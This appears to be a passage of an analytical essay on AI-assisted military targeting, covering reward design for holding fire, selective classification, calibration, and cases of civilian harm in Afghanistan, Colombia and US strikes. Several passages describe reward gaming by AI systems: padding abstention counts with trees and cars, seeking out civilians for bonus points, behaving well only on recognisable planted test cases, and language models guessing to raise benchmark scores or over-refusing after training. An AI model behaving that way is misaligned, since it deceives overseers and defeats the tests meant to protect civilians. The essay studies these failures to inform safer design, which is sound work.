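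Software can also do part of the checking. Comparing new satellite photographs with old ones could have revealed the wall and separate entrance at Minab, and Semafor notes that reviewers had little reason to doubt the entry without this comparison. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies current practice can speed up such errors.

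The combat record so far gives the defenders little support. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven's software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The military rejected the survivor's claim. Shabibi also examined Somalia, where strikes and civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived, but Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes that policy changes contributed to the rise. To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes it assisted, and the military keeps that secret.

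### Counting refusals

Records of reviewers' rejection rates, the share of proposed targets they turn down or send back for more evidence, could help settle the argument. If 10 per cent of proposals are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error has about a one in 200 chance of approving 50 in a row. A reviewer who catches only half the errors has about an 8 per cent chance. A long run of approved proposals from a system with a known error rate is therefore a good reason to examine how the reviewer works.

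A low rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own. A reviewer may reject almost nothing because the software is excellent, because earlier staff have already removed the bad proposals, or because the reviewer isn't reading the files. An auditor could distinguish these cases by having a second team, with no deadline, examine a random sample of approved targets. If that team found hardly any errors, the low rejection rate would be a good sign.

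Comparing rejection rates across reviewers and hours would reveal more about pressure. Suppose a unit distributes its proposals at random, and its officers reject 8 per cent in the first hour of a shift and 2 per cent in the last. The proposals are equally good on average, so the officers must be judging them differently, perhaps because they are tired or because the queue has grown. If the fall appeared only on days when headquarters demanded more targets, the demand would be the more likely cause. Time stamps would also show whether rejections come mainly from long reviews, in which case officers are probably missing mistakes in the shorter ones.

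Neither Israel nor the United States seems to have published how often officers reject the targets that Lavender or Maven proposes. Like the ratio of enemy bodies counted to weapons captured in Vietnam, a rejection rate would stay reliable only if it did not affect careers. An officer ordered to reject 5 per cent of proposals could reject every twentieth one without reading the file.

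## Rewarding correct abstention: the arithmetic and its limits

A reward that counts only kills gives a targeting system nothing for leaving a civilian alone. One proposed remedy is to reward correct abstention, much as some armies have given soldiers awards for holding fire. Its effect depends on the reward values designers assign to four possible outcomes.

| | The target is lawful | The person is protected |
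|---|---|---|
| The system strikes | +1 | −*L* |
| The system holds fire | −*M* | +*A* |

Here *L* is the penalty for an unlawful strike, *A* the bonus for sparing a protected person and *M* the penalty for missing a lawful target. If *p* is the probability that the target is lawful, the two choices are worth, on average:

striking = *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

holding fire = (1 − *p*)*A* − *pM*

Striking scores better when *p*(1 + *M*) is greater than (1 − *p*)(*L* + *A*), which happens when *p* is above

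engagement threshold = (*L* + *A*)/(1 + *M* + *L* + *A*)

| What the reward includes | *L* | *A* | *M* | Engagement threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful kills only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A penalty for unlawful strikes | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A smaller penalty, and a bonus for sparing people | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Equal penalties for unlawful strikes and missed targets | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.47 |

When only lawful kills count, a strike with a 1 per cent chance of hitting a lawful target is worth 0.01 points and holding fire is worth nothing, so the system scores best by striking whenever there is any chance that the target is lawful. If unlawful kills count too, as they did in Vietnam, every kill earns a point, whatever the chance that the target was lawful. A penalty of 9 for unlawful strikes raises the probability needed to justify a strike to 90 per cent, and so does a penalty of 4 with a bonus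 of 5 for correctly holding fire. Commanders who fear an over-cautious system might also ask for a penalty on missed targets. If that penalty is 9 as well, the threshold falls to 47 per cent, and the system will strike some people who are more likely to be protected than not.

### Why a bonus can attract a system to bystanders

*L* and *A* affect a single decision only through their sum. When the person in view is protected, striking scores nine points less than holding fire, whether the penalty is 4 and the bonus 5 or the penalty is 9 and there is no bonus. The version with the bonus gives the system five more points whichever choice it makes.

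Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note a similar equivalence in exams, where penalizing wrong answers works like giving partial credit for blank ones. The choice between the two makes no difference in an exam because every candidate faces the same number of questions, but it can matter for a drone, whose route partly determines how many people it meets.

Suppose a drone can patrol either a stretch of front with ten enemy tanks or a town with 100 civilians and no enemy. With a penalty of 9 for each civilian killed and no bonus for sparing one, the front is worth ten points and the town is worth nothing. With a penalty of 4 and a bonus of 5, the front is still worth ten points, but the town is worth 500 if the drone spares everyone and 491 if it kills one civilian by mistake. The drone would gain points from meeting civilians as long as it struck fewer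 than five in every nine. It could also gain points by returning to people it had already spared, unless the designers found a way to give the bonus only once per person.

A penalty for missed targets creates the opposite problem. With *L* = 9, *A* = 0 and *M* = 1, if a target has an even chance of being lawful, the system loses half a point on average by holding fire and four points by striking. It would score higher by never examining the target, so training could favour routes or sensor settings that miss doubtful cases.

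Designers can avoid both problems by awarding the bonus only on a fixed set of cases that the system cannot choose or add to. But a larger penalty would then have the same effect. Some training methods cancel the bonus anyway, because they score each attempt at a case against the average of other attempts at the same case.

### What the numbers cannot settle

A threshold of 90 per cent is not a legal standard. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the legal scholar Michael Schmitt welcomes the Pentagon's decision to adopt a presumption of civilian status, but argues that some doubt does not always bar an attack. He argues that the certainty required depends on the circumstances, and that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the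 target is more valuable. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, express this kind of judgement in formulae, but warn readers against applying them mechanically and decline to name a threshold. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, criticises weighing certainty against the target's value, which he calls the "Balancing Approach".

If engineers applied such balancing literally, the reward could favour striking a target that is probably civilian. If a particularly valuable target earned ten points instead of one, a penalty of 9 would give a threshold of only 47 per cent. At that threshold, most of the evidence points to civilian status, and Schmitt and two colleagues argued in 2016 that the Pentagon should at least presume civilian status in such cases. The payoffs can be used to work out which behaviour a reward encourages, but not whether a strike is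 lawful or right. A designer might reasonably prohibit some strikes whatever they would score.

### How a classifier can decline to answer

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should reject a case instead of labelling it. Suppose a right answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of *c*. The average penalty for answering is then the probability that the answer is wrong, so the classifier should answer only when that probability is below *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels and *c* = 0.2. Applied to targeting, the classifier would answer "target" when the probability of a target was above 0.8 and "not a target" when it was below 0.2, and would reject everything in between. An estimate precise enough to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96 would be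 unnecessary, because the answer would be "target" either way.

Rejecting more cases lowers the error rate, but with diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), a physics paper that builds on Chow's work, explains that the slope of the trade-off equals the rejection threshold, *c*. Rejecting another 100 cases removes about 20 wrong answers and 80 right ones when *c* is near 0.2, but about two wrong answers and 98 right ones when it is near 0.02. An army that wanted very few unlawful strikes would have to accept that many of the additional abstentions would spare lawful targets.

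Later researchers developed this into selective classification. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that labels each case and one that accepts or rejects the label. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier accepts, and selective risk, in its simplest form, is the error rate among those cases. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to balance coverage against risk. Designers can set a maximum error rate and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise the error rate.

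The choice between fixing the error rate and fixing coverage matters most when conditions get worse. Say a recogniser sees 100 figures a day and can reliably label 90 of them in clear weather but only 40 in fog. If its designers fix the error rate, it will label about 40 on a foggy day. If they fix coverage at 80 per cent, it must also label another 40 that it cannot see well. A minimum coverage therefore works like an output quota for reviewers. An overall error rate can also hide whom the errors harm, because a 2 per cent error rate might consist entirely of protected people labelled as targets.

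For at least twenty years, military engineers have worked on classifiers that can abstain. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, combined radar sensors without assigning an explicit penalty to each kind of mistake. The results depended on the acceptable error rates, the maximum share of rejections and how common each target was. Turnbaugh (2009), in *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, let a radar classifier return a "non-declaration" instead of naming a target. *ELC* (2026) described a classifier of radar pulses that rejects a pulse when its uncertainty is too high. None of the three systems includes a bonus for abstaining.

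Turnbaugh also added a detector for "out-of-library" targets, types the classifier had not been trained on. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes rejecting a case because it is unlike the training data, as this detector does, from rejecting it because it is ambiguous. A recogniser trained only on strike videos might not classify a surrendering soldier as ambiguous, and would then hold fire only if it detected that his posture was new. Even a good out-of-library detector might miss him, since he is still a soldier in a familiar uniform.

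A system can also defer a doubtful case to a person, which is worthwhile in the off-switch game when the operator is reliable. Suppose *L* = 9, with no bonus and no penalty for missed targets. If the operator never errs and the delay from asking takes a tenth of a point off the score, deferring scores best whenever *p* is between 10 per cent and about 99 per cent. The option to defer therefore raises the threshold at which the system should strike on its own from 90 per cent to about 99 per cent.

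Real operators make mistakes, and research on learning to defer accounts for them. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) presents a training method that counts the machine's errors on the cases it decides and the expert's errors on the cases it defers. If an operator identifies people well by day but poorly at night, the system can learn to defer more often by day. Chow's rule uses only the machine's uncertainty and a fixed penalty for rejection, so it would treat equally uncertain cases the same way at both times. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the method to several experts.

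Learning to defer has a weakness when reviewers are already under pressure to meet output targets. Hurried officers would judge poorly, so a system trained on their decisions would learn to defer to them less, although the better remedy would be to give them more time.

### Tests that reward guessing

Language models show what happens when a score gives no credit for declining. Their behaviour is now directly relevant to targeting because Air Force Times reported in 2026 that the Maven targeting system used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

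Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score below an answer containing falsehoods. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when its confidence is low, and developers who compete on these tests have reason to train models that guess. A weapon that earned points only for lawful kills would also be rewarded for guessing, and its confidence threshold for firing would likewise be zero.

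Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. For a confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so a threshold of 90 per cent requires a penalty of 9. This rule gives the same threshold as the engagement formula when there is no bonus for correct abstention and no penalty for a missed target. Researchers often use a penalty of only 1, which, as *TIAR* (2026) points out, fixes the threshold at 50 per cent however hard the questions are.

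Stating the penalty in the instructions may not be enough to make a model abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, warned 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models still declined less than 1 per cent of the questions in most cases, and got more than 10 per cent wrong.

Training with the penalty worked much better. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 1, it declined to answer 60 per cent of the hard puzzles and 10 per cent of the easier ones, and its overall error rate fell from 15 per cent to below 2 per cent. On mathematics problems, a penalty of 10 cut a second model's wrong answers from 11.4 per cent to 2.75 per cent, but right answers also fell, from about 89 per cent to 63 per cent. The model lost roughly three right answers for each wrong one it avoided. That is worthwhile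 if a wrong answer does more harm than three right ones do good, as most people would say an unlawful strike does.

### When nobody learns who was spared

These experiments had answer keys, but a commander rarely finds out whether someone a drone left alone was a farmer or a fighter. Nobody can therefore be sure when an abstention was correct and should be rewarded.

The available evidence is also biased toward mistakes. A spared fighter may attack later, whereas a spared civilian usually goes home and leaves no record. If 90 of 100 decisions to hold fire are right, five of the ten spared fighters attack later, and investigators identify two of the 90 civilians, the records will contain five mistakes and two successes. A commander who trusted those records would conclude that the system was too cautious and might ask the designers to raise the penalty for missed targets.

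Unlawful strikes can go unrecorded too. Just Security cites an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. If a training system applied a penalty of 9 to only one unlawful strike in 31, the average penalty would be about 0.29, and the threshold would fall from 90 per cent to about 22. (Not every strike that kills civilians is unlawful, so this illustrates the effect of missing records and does not estimate it for Iraq.)

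Auditors could investigate a random sample of decisions to hold fire. If they checked one in ten, they could award 50 points for each checked decision that proved correct, instead of five for every correct decision, and the average bonus would be the same. The sample has to be random because a system that earned bonuses mainly where checking was easy could learn to hold fire only there. Some cases will remain unresolved. Counting them as correct would reward the system for holding fire when nobody could find out the truth. Leaving them out would limit the bonus to cases where the person was easy to identify, and the system was probably least likely to attack those people anyway.

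Checking whether abstentions were correct also requires investigators. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished the military's "civilian environment teams" and other mechanisms meant to limit harm to civilians. Air Force Times reported that he had also cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. One person could hardly investigate strikes properly, let alone decisions not to strike.

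Planted test cases avoid most of this difficulty. With no weapon attached to the system, testers can insert recordings of people whose status they already know into its ordinary queue. If the system spares all of 300 planted protected people, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such cases is below about 1 per cent. The system also cannot raise its score by seeking out more planted cases. But the recordings must resemble what the system meets in the field, and they will not reveal kinds of mistakes that no tester thought to include. If the system is trained on planted cases that it can distinguish from real ones, it could learn to hold fire only on the planted ones.

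### Paying for every abstention

Designers who can't tell good abstentions from bad ones might reward them all. Some researchers do this with language models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses an adjustable reward for "I don't know", and *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats a similar reward as a setting that controls how often the model gives up.

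A weapon would then earn *A* points for holding fire, whoever was in view. With no penalty for missed targets, the threshold becomes (*L* + *A*)/(1 + *L*). If *L* is 9, a bonus of half a point raises the threshold from 90 to 95 per cent. Once the bonus reaches 1, the system never gains by striking, because even a certain hit on a lawful target earns only one point. Setting *L* = 4 and *A* = 5, which gave a sensible threshold when only correct abstentions earned the bonus, would also stop every strike.

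Some people would welcome a weapon that never fired, but the army that bought it would probably replace its reward with a more aggressive one. Until then, the system could easily collect the bonus for abstaining by marking trees, sheep and parked cars as possible targets and then declining to attack them. Its abstention count would be about as uninformative as a padded body count.

A system can also learn to refuse everything even when abstaining earns no bonus. Mohamadi and colleagues' logic-puzzle model declined every question when the penalty for a wrong answer was 20. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97 per cent of the easy puzzles for a period, then recovered. *KARL* (2026) found that even a penalty of 1 can cause excessive abstention early in training. Once the model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts score the same and it can learn nothing more from them.

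Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically how training can make a model abstain too often. If answering everything loses points on average, training makes the model less inclined to answer. When one shared tendency governs many questions, the model also stops answering those it could answer well, and then receives fewer scores that might correct the mistake. Designers usually add a term that holds the model close to its original behaviour, but that term weakens at the same rate. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the model seems to be improving. In one experiment, it took no more than ten training steps for a model to stop answering questions it could still solve. A targeting system would meet the first condition where most people in view are civilians, because striking everyone would lose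 many points.

The opposite error can occur in the same training run. A penalty of 4.5 should produce a threshold of 82 per cent, but when answers have become rare, a common training method rescales the scores so that the penalty acts as if it were 1. The model then learns a threshold of 50 per cent. A designer who checked only the reward function would still see a penalty of 4.5 and miss the change.

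One response is to adjust the reward during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a larger reward for declining questions that the model is likely to get wrong, and reduces it if the model starts declining too much. Che and colleagues prefer to remove abstention from training and apply the threshold only when the model is in use. Their model always answers and reports how likely it is to be right. Part of its reward is a Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if not). This score is highest on average when the reported probability matches the true chance of being right. If the true chance is 80 per cent, reporting 80 per cent scores 0.84 on average and reporting 99 per cent scores about 0.80.

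For targeting, this would mean training a recogniser to give calibrated probabilities, with no reward for striking or holding fire. A commander could then raise the strike threshold without retraining the recogniser. This seems a better starting point than an abstention bonus, though it still requires training cases with known answers.

### Confident and wrong

How well a threshold works depends on how well calibrated the system's probabilities are. A system is well calibrated if, among the targets to which it assigns a 90 per cent chance of being lawful, about 90 per cent really are. With a penalty of 9, a strike at a true probability of 95 per cent earns half a point on average. If the true probability is 80 per cent but the system reports 95 per cent, it still strikes, and loses one point on average each time. Raising the penalty slightly would not help, because a reported probability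 of 95 per cent clears any threshold below that.

The US Air Force has seen a much larger error. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental program that had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile from a sensor looking at an oblique angle. The Air Force then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, which was almost directly overhead. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time but 90 per cent confident. If each correct detection had led to a lawful strike and each wrong one to an unlawful strike, the average strike would have lost 6.5 points. It would have broken even if the program had been right as often as its confidence implied.

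Changes in weather can cause a similar problem. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60 per cent overall and below 30 per cent in adverse conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Confidence figures that were accurate on average could therefore be far too high in fog. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when probability estimates are badly wrong, and that separate thresholds for different classes may help.

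Doubt expressed in words is no more reliable a guide. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that about 75 per cent of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge, so an operator who questioned only the hedged answers would have missed those errors. Hedging did carry some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for unhedged answers.

Miscalibration is fairly easy to detect with the right test data. If the Air Force's new sensor made 20 detections at 90 per cent confidence, about 18 should be right, but only about five would be. Kalai and colleagues suggest auditing language models by setting different confidence thresholds and comparing accuracy and errors at each one. Testers could do the same with a target recogniser, but they would need to repeat the audit for every new sensor, season and region, since good calibration in one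 setting does not guarantee it in another.

### Rare targets

Even an accurate recogniser can be wrong about half the people it marks as targets. Suppose a drone observes 2,000 people, of whom 100 are lawful targets and 1,900 are protected. Its recogniser classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly, so it marks 95 lawful targets and 95 protected people, and half of its alarms are false. If a correct strike earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, striking on an alarm loses four points on average.

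A well-calibrated system would assign each of these alarms a 50 per cent probability of being correct and hold fire. But if a system's training images showed equal numbers of lawful targets and protected people, 95 per cent of its alarms would have been correct in training, and it would strike if it used that figure in the field.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a fatal false alarm during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its crew shot the jet down, killing both airmen. Friendly aircraft were much more common in that sky than enemy missiles. A British inquiry blamed several factors, including how the Patriot classified targets and the rules for firing.

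The abstention bonus can hide this problem in the total score. With *L* = 4 and *A* = 5, the drone in the example would earn 9,025 points for the 1,805 people it correctly spared and lose 285 on its strikes, for a total of 8,740. Its designers might be pleased with that score even though half the people it killed were protected. They would learn more from separate error rates for lawful targets and protected people, adjusted to the mix expected in the field.

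A second sensor can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Requiring both to agree would leave about 90 lawful targets and five false alarms, so about 95 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. But if a farmer's spade looks like a rifle to both sensors, the second doesn't help. Laine's radar experiments suggested that reducing the correlation between sensors may improve target recognition.

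With one sensor, the recogniser would have to classify at least 99.4 per cent of protected people correctly for 90 per cent of its alarms to be correct. To show this accuracy with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to include about 540 protected people in the tests, and the system would have to spare all of them.

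## What happened when armies tried to reward restraint

Designers can change a targeting system's reward for holding fire by editing a number, but armies have to work with medals, leave, promotion and the results they ask officers to report. The Colombian army began to rank captures and surrenders above kills in 2007, and in 2010 NATO commanders in Afghanistan considered decorating soldiers for holding fire. Both forces were also changing their rules or punishing offenders around the same time, which makes the effect of any reward hard to isolate.

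### A medal for not firing

In April 2010, Nick Carter, the British major general who commanded NATO troops in southern Afghanistan, proposed an award for "courageous restraint", which would recognize soldiers who accepted personal risk to avoid harming civilians. He made the proposal to Michael Hall, the senior enlisted soldier in NATO's Afghan force, during Hall's visit to Kandahar Airfield. A NATO advisory team supported the principle, writing that "sometimes the most effective bullet is the bullet not fired."

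General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the whole force, agreed that restraint deserved recognition but did not think a new medal was the right way to give it. National Review reports that he cited a photograph of a Marine shielding an Afghan man and child with his body. McChrystal said the Marine had shown as much courage as anyone he had seen on the battlefield. Hall said commanders were looking at ways to use existing awards.

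Critics objected that restraint puts other soldiers at risk. The U.S. Naval Institute's *A Medal For Courageous Restraint?*, a blog post by a writer who had not served, predicted that the medal would mark its recipient as someone who had endangered comrades when shooting would have sufficed. By July, a chain email claimed that President Obama's team had designed the medal and hinted that most recipients would be dead. Snopes (2010) found that the idea had come from NATO commanders and that no such medal existed.

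Carter's proposal therefore can't show whether a medal would have worked. A medal would probably have applied to few of the decisions that matter. A commander can nominate a Marine who shields a child in front of a camera, but when an officer decides not to bomb a distant house, there is often no witness and no proof that civilians were inside.

### What changed in Afghanistan without a medal

NATO had already restricted its use of force. In a July 2009 directive, McChrystal told leaders to limit air strikes and other heavy fire on homes and other places likely to contain civilians. He also rejected the body count as a measure of success: "We will not win based on the number of Taliban killed."

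Felter and Shapiro (2017) report in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* that NATO forces killed or wounded about one civilian for every 25 combat incidents before McChrystal's orders and about one for every 50 afterwards. Because fighting increased that summer, the rate could have fallen even if soldiers had harmed as many civilians as before. But the number of civilian casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan government forces also fell, by 28 per cent in the year after the orders, and civilian deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third.

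The rate began to fall in late May 2009, almost a year before Carter proposed the award and over a month before the written directive. Felter and Shapiro credit the emphasis that NATO's commander placed on civilian casualties. This is plausible, but they compare the same force before and after, without comparing it to a similar force that kept the old policy. One Ranger commander told them that a major reason his men complied was fear of getting their unit into trouble with senior leaders, which is closer to a threat of punishment than to a reward.

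Restraint may also have helped the war effort. In Iraq, after a typical incident in which coalition forces harmed civilians, insurgents carried out about two extra attacks in the district over the next two weeks. Residents of the province also gave about 1.6 fewer tips in the week after the incident. A NATO study in Afghanistan found that attacks stayed higher for 14 weeks after the NATO-led force killed civilians. Felter once led the advisory team that produced this study and promoted courageous restraint, so he had an interest in the result, but the Iraqi results also link civilian harm to more attacks.

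The benefits of restraint come too late, and are spread too widely, to help much in a firefight. Felter and Shapiro describe a Ranger platoon under fire from a thick-walled compound, with one man seriously wounded. The platoon asked for a helicopter missile strike, but commanders refused and told it to withdraw. If the refusal prevented any attacks, it protected whichever troops were in the district over the following weeks. A reward for restraint could in principle compensate the soldiers who took the risk.

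Sometimes the unit that shows restraint also benefits from it. In January 2010 a crowd in Garmsir, angered by a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran, threw rocks and bricks at a Marine battalion. Several Marines suffered concussions, but none escalated the use of force, although their rules would have allowed it. Over the next few months the battalion was among the most successful in Afghanistan at finding roadside bombs, largely because of tips from residents.

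Felter and Shapiro's evidence about the danger to troops is testimony, and they do not estimate how many soldiers died because of the restrictions. They concede that limits on firepower protected the Taliban, which probably contributed to a rise in total civilian deaths that year, since the Taliban caused most of them. Their concession is the best support for the objection that restraint encourages the enemy, though it concerns the rules on firepower, not the award. When General David Petraeus took over in July 2010, he kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but made protecting troops an equal duty and barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions.

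### Colombia ranks captures above kills

In 2007 Colombia's military leadership issued a directive that ranked demobilisations (fighters who surrender and leave their group) and captures above deaths in combat. The army had rewarded kills for years, and this directive, unlike Carter's medal, changed its stated priorities.

Captures had counted before, but they could not replace kills. Human Rights Watch (2017) found a directive from 2003 or 2004 that required a brigade commander to report at least 150 enemies killed and 500 captured to qualify for a distinguished service award. A commander with 600 captures and 100 kills would not have qualified. A ranking that put captures first would have favoured that commander, if superiors followed it. It would also have made fraud harder, because a farmer who is captured rather than killed can tell a judge that he was never a guerrilla.

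Killings of civilians fell steeply, but the timing does not clearly show that the new ranking was the cause. The peace tribunal's count of deaths peaked in 2007. That November the defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, ordered major changes that included giving civilian courts more power to investigate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colombia civilians caught in war against insurgents*. Killings were still occurring in the department of Meta in March 2008. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Alston, 2010) describes a possible reduction since late 2008. That was about a year after Santos's order, but very soon after the scandal over the murdered men from Soacha and the dismissals that followed.

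The army may also have kept some of its old rewards. After Alston's visit in June 2009, UN News' *UN expert voices concern over murders committed by Colombian security forces* reported that he was expected to recommend removing every incentive for soldiers to kill, which suggests that some remained.

Punishment was increasing too. In its human rights policy, Colombia's Ministry of Defense admitted that the forces had grown quickly and that controls had not kept up, and it promised to strengthen inspections, review discipline and reform military justice. WOLA, a human rights organisation in Washington, attributes part of the army's improvement to greater accountability, and says American pressure helped bring it about. By 2019, according to the government, courts had convicted at least 1,176 members of the security forces over the killings.

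In the economists' model of the Colombian officer, a weaker reward and better courts can reduce murders equally, so the fall in murders alone is not enough to tell which caused it. Real fighting should also fall if the reward is weaker, but not if only the courts improve.

Genuine kills dropped sharply after 2008, but soldiers who feared prosecution may also have avoided real combat, a possibility the simple model ignores. Monthly figures for the period between the 2007 directive and the Soacha scandal would be more informative, because the ranking had already changed and the dismissals had not begun. Even those figures would include any effect of Santos's order on the courts.

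### The 2019 orders

Twelve years after the re-ranking, the army went back to asking for higher totals. The New York Times' *Colombia Army’s New Kill Orders Send Chills Down Ranks* (2019) described the change, based on written orders and interviews with three senior officers. In January 2019 the new army commander, General Nicacio Martínez, gathered his top 50 generals and colonels in a hangar outside Bogotá. Each found a form to fill in with the previous year's "arithmetic sum of surrenders, captures and deaths" and a goal for the coming year. The officers interviewed said they were told to double the figure, and Martínez soon signed a written order repeating the demand.

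A plain sum gives a death the same weight as a surrender. Suppose a brigade had recorded 30 surrenders, 25 captures and five deaths, a total of 60. It could reach 120 by persuading 60 more fighters to surrender or by killing 60 more people. The form therefore gave commanders no reason to prefer captures to killings, despite the 2007 ranking.

Under an order of 19 February, commanders were to launch operations with "60 to 70 percent credibility or exactitude". Officers said the previous standard had been at least 85 per cent. If those percentages were accurate, 30 to 40 of every hundred operations launched at the minimum would go wrong, up from 15. In terms of the payoff table for targeting systems, the old standard corresponds to a penalty of about 5.7 for a wrong attack, and the new one to a penalty between 1.5 and 2.3.

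Martínez acknowledged the orders but said that the lower figure applied only to planning missions, not to carrying them out, and that commanders had chosen different goals, some well short of doubling. The officers described other pressure, including extra leave for units with more combat kills and a slide headed "Days Without Combat" that listed how long each brigade had gone without fighting. *Colombia's army chief in the corner* (Kincaid, 2019) reports that soldiers and mid-level commanders gave RCN Radio a similar account. One soldier said that troops established only whether a man had a weapon, not which group he belonged to.

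The officers told the Times that suspicious killings had already begun. Around 22 April soldiers killed Dimar Torres, a former guerrilla who had disarmed under the peace agreement, and villagers found troops near his body and a half-dug grave. The defence minister said that Torres had died in a struggle over a soldier's weapon, but days later the general in charge of the region apologised. These accounts don't establish that the soldiers killed Torres to meet a target or earn leave.

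The army responded within days of the article, saying it would modify the instructions, according to AFP's *Colombian army to reword controversial policy on kill orders* (2019). Two ministers complained to the newspaper, which stood by its reporting. Casey's *Colombia’s Congress Debates Censuring Defense Minister Over Army Kill Orders* (2019) reports that the House of Representatives debated in June whether to censure the defence minister.

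President Iván Duque also appointed a commission, which concluded that the orders put captures and surrenders ahead of kills. José Miguel Vivanco of Human Rights Watch replied that the commission's experts had not evaluated the order to double results or the "Days Without Combat" slide, according to Colombia Reports. Those two documents showed most clearly what the army was asking for. The orders had changed the target and the required certainty within weeks of each other, so even a careful count of unlawful deaths that spring could not have isolated the effect of changing the target.

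### Counting civilian harm

An army can also count the harm it wants to avoid. In August 2022, after press reports on botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon published a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions for reducing civilian harm. Under the plan, the Pentagon placed specialists in the regional commands, created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and ordered a shared database of incidents. Some of the staff served as a "red team" assigned to challenge proposed strikes.

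The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), judged that by February 2025 seven of the objectives were mostly complete and four were partly complete. That month officials proposed scaling back or abolishing much of the work. By the end of September none of the objectives was fully complete. The army had stopped paying for the database, and many of the specialists had left or moved to other jobs. As of April 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a formal decision, and federal law still required both the center and a policy on civilian casualties.

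ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Hegseth polled his top commanders in early 2025 about cuts to the programme. Nine chose to cut the staff by 65 per cent but keep the programme working, and two rejected all the cuts he offered. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of hitting the wrong targets. The total staff nevertheless fell from just under 200 to around two dozen. In April 2026 a senior official proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 people. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that no American delegation attended a meeting on civilian harm at NATO headquarters that September, although the United States had co-founded the group that met.

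The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) says that the center also developed a map layer showing the civilian environment for the Maven targeting system. In one exercise, an AI assistant the center had built cut the time staff needed to validate such information by 97 per cent, though that figure does not measure accuracy. The center's staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025.

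It is unclear how much the cuts contributed to the civilian deaths that followed. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argue in *From Promise to Peril* that the retreat contributed to more civilian casualties, and the Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by its operations in 2025. But the United States also began major bombing campaigns in Yemen and then Iran, which would have raised the toll under any policy. The mistaken entry for the school in Minab was years old, so specialists had failed to catch it while the programme was still growing. A larger staff of specialists might have caught it in 2026, but that is a guess.

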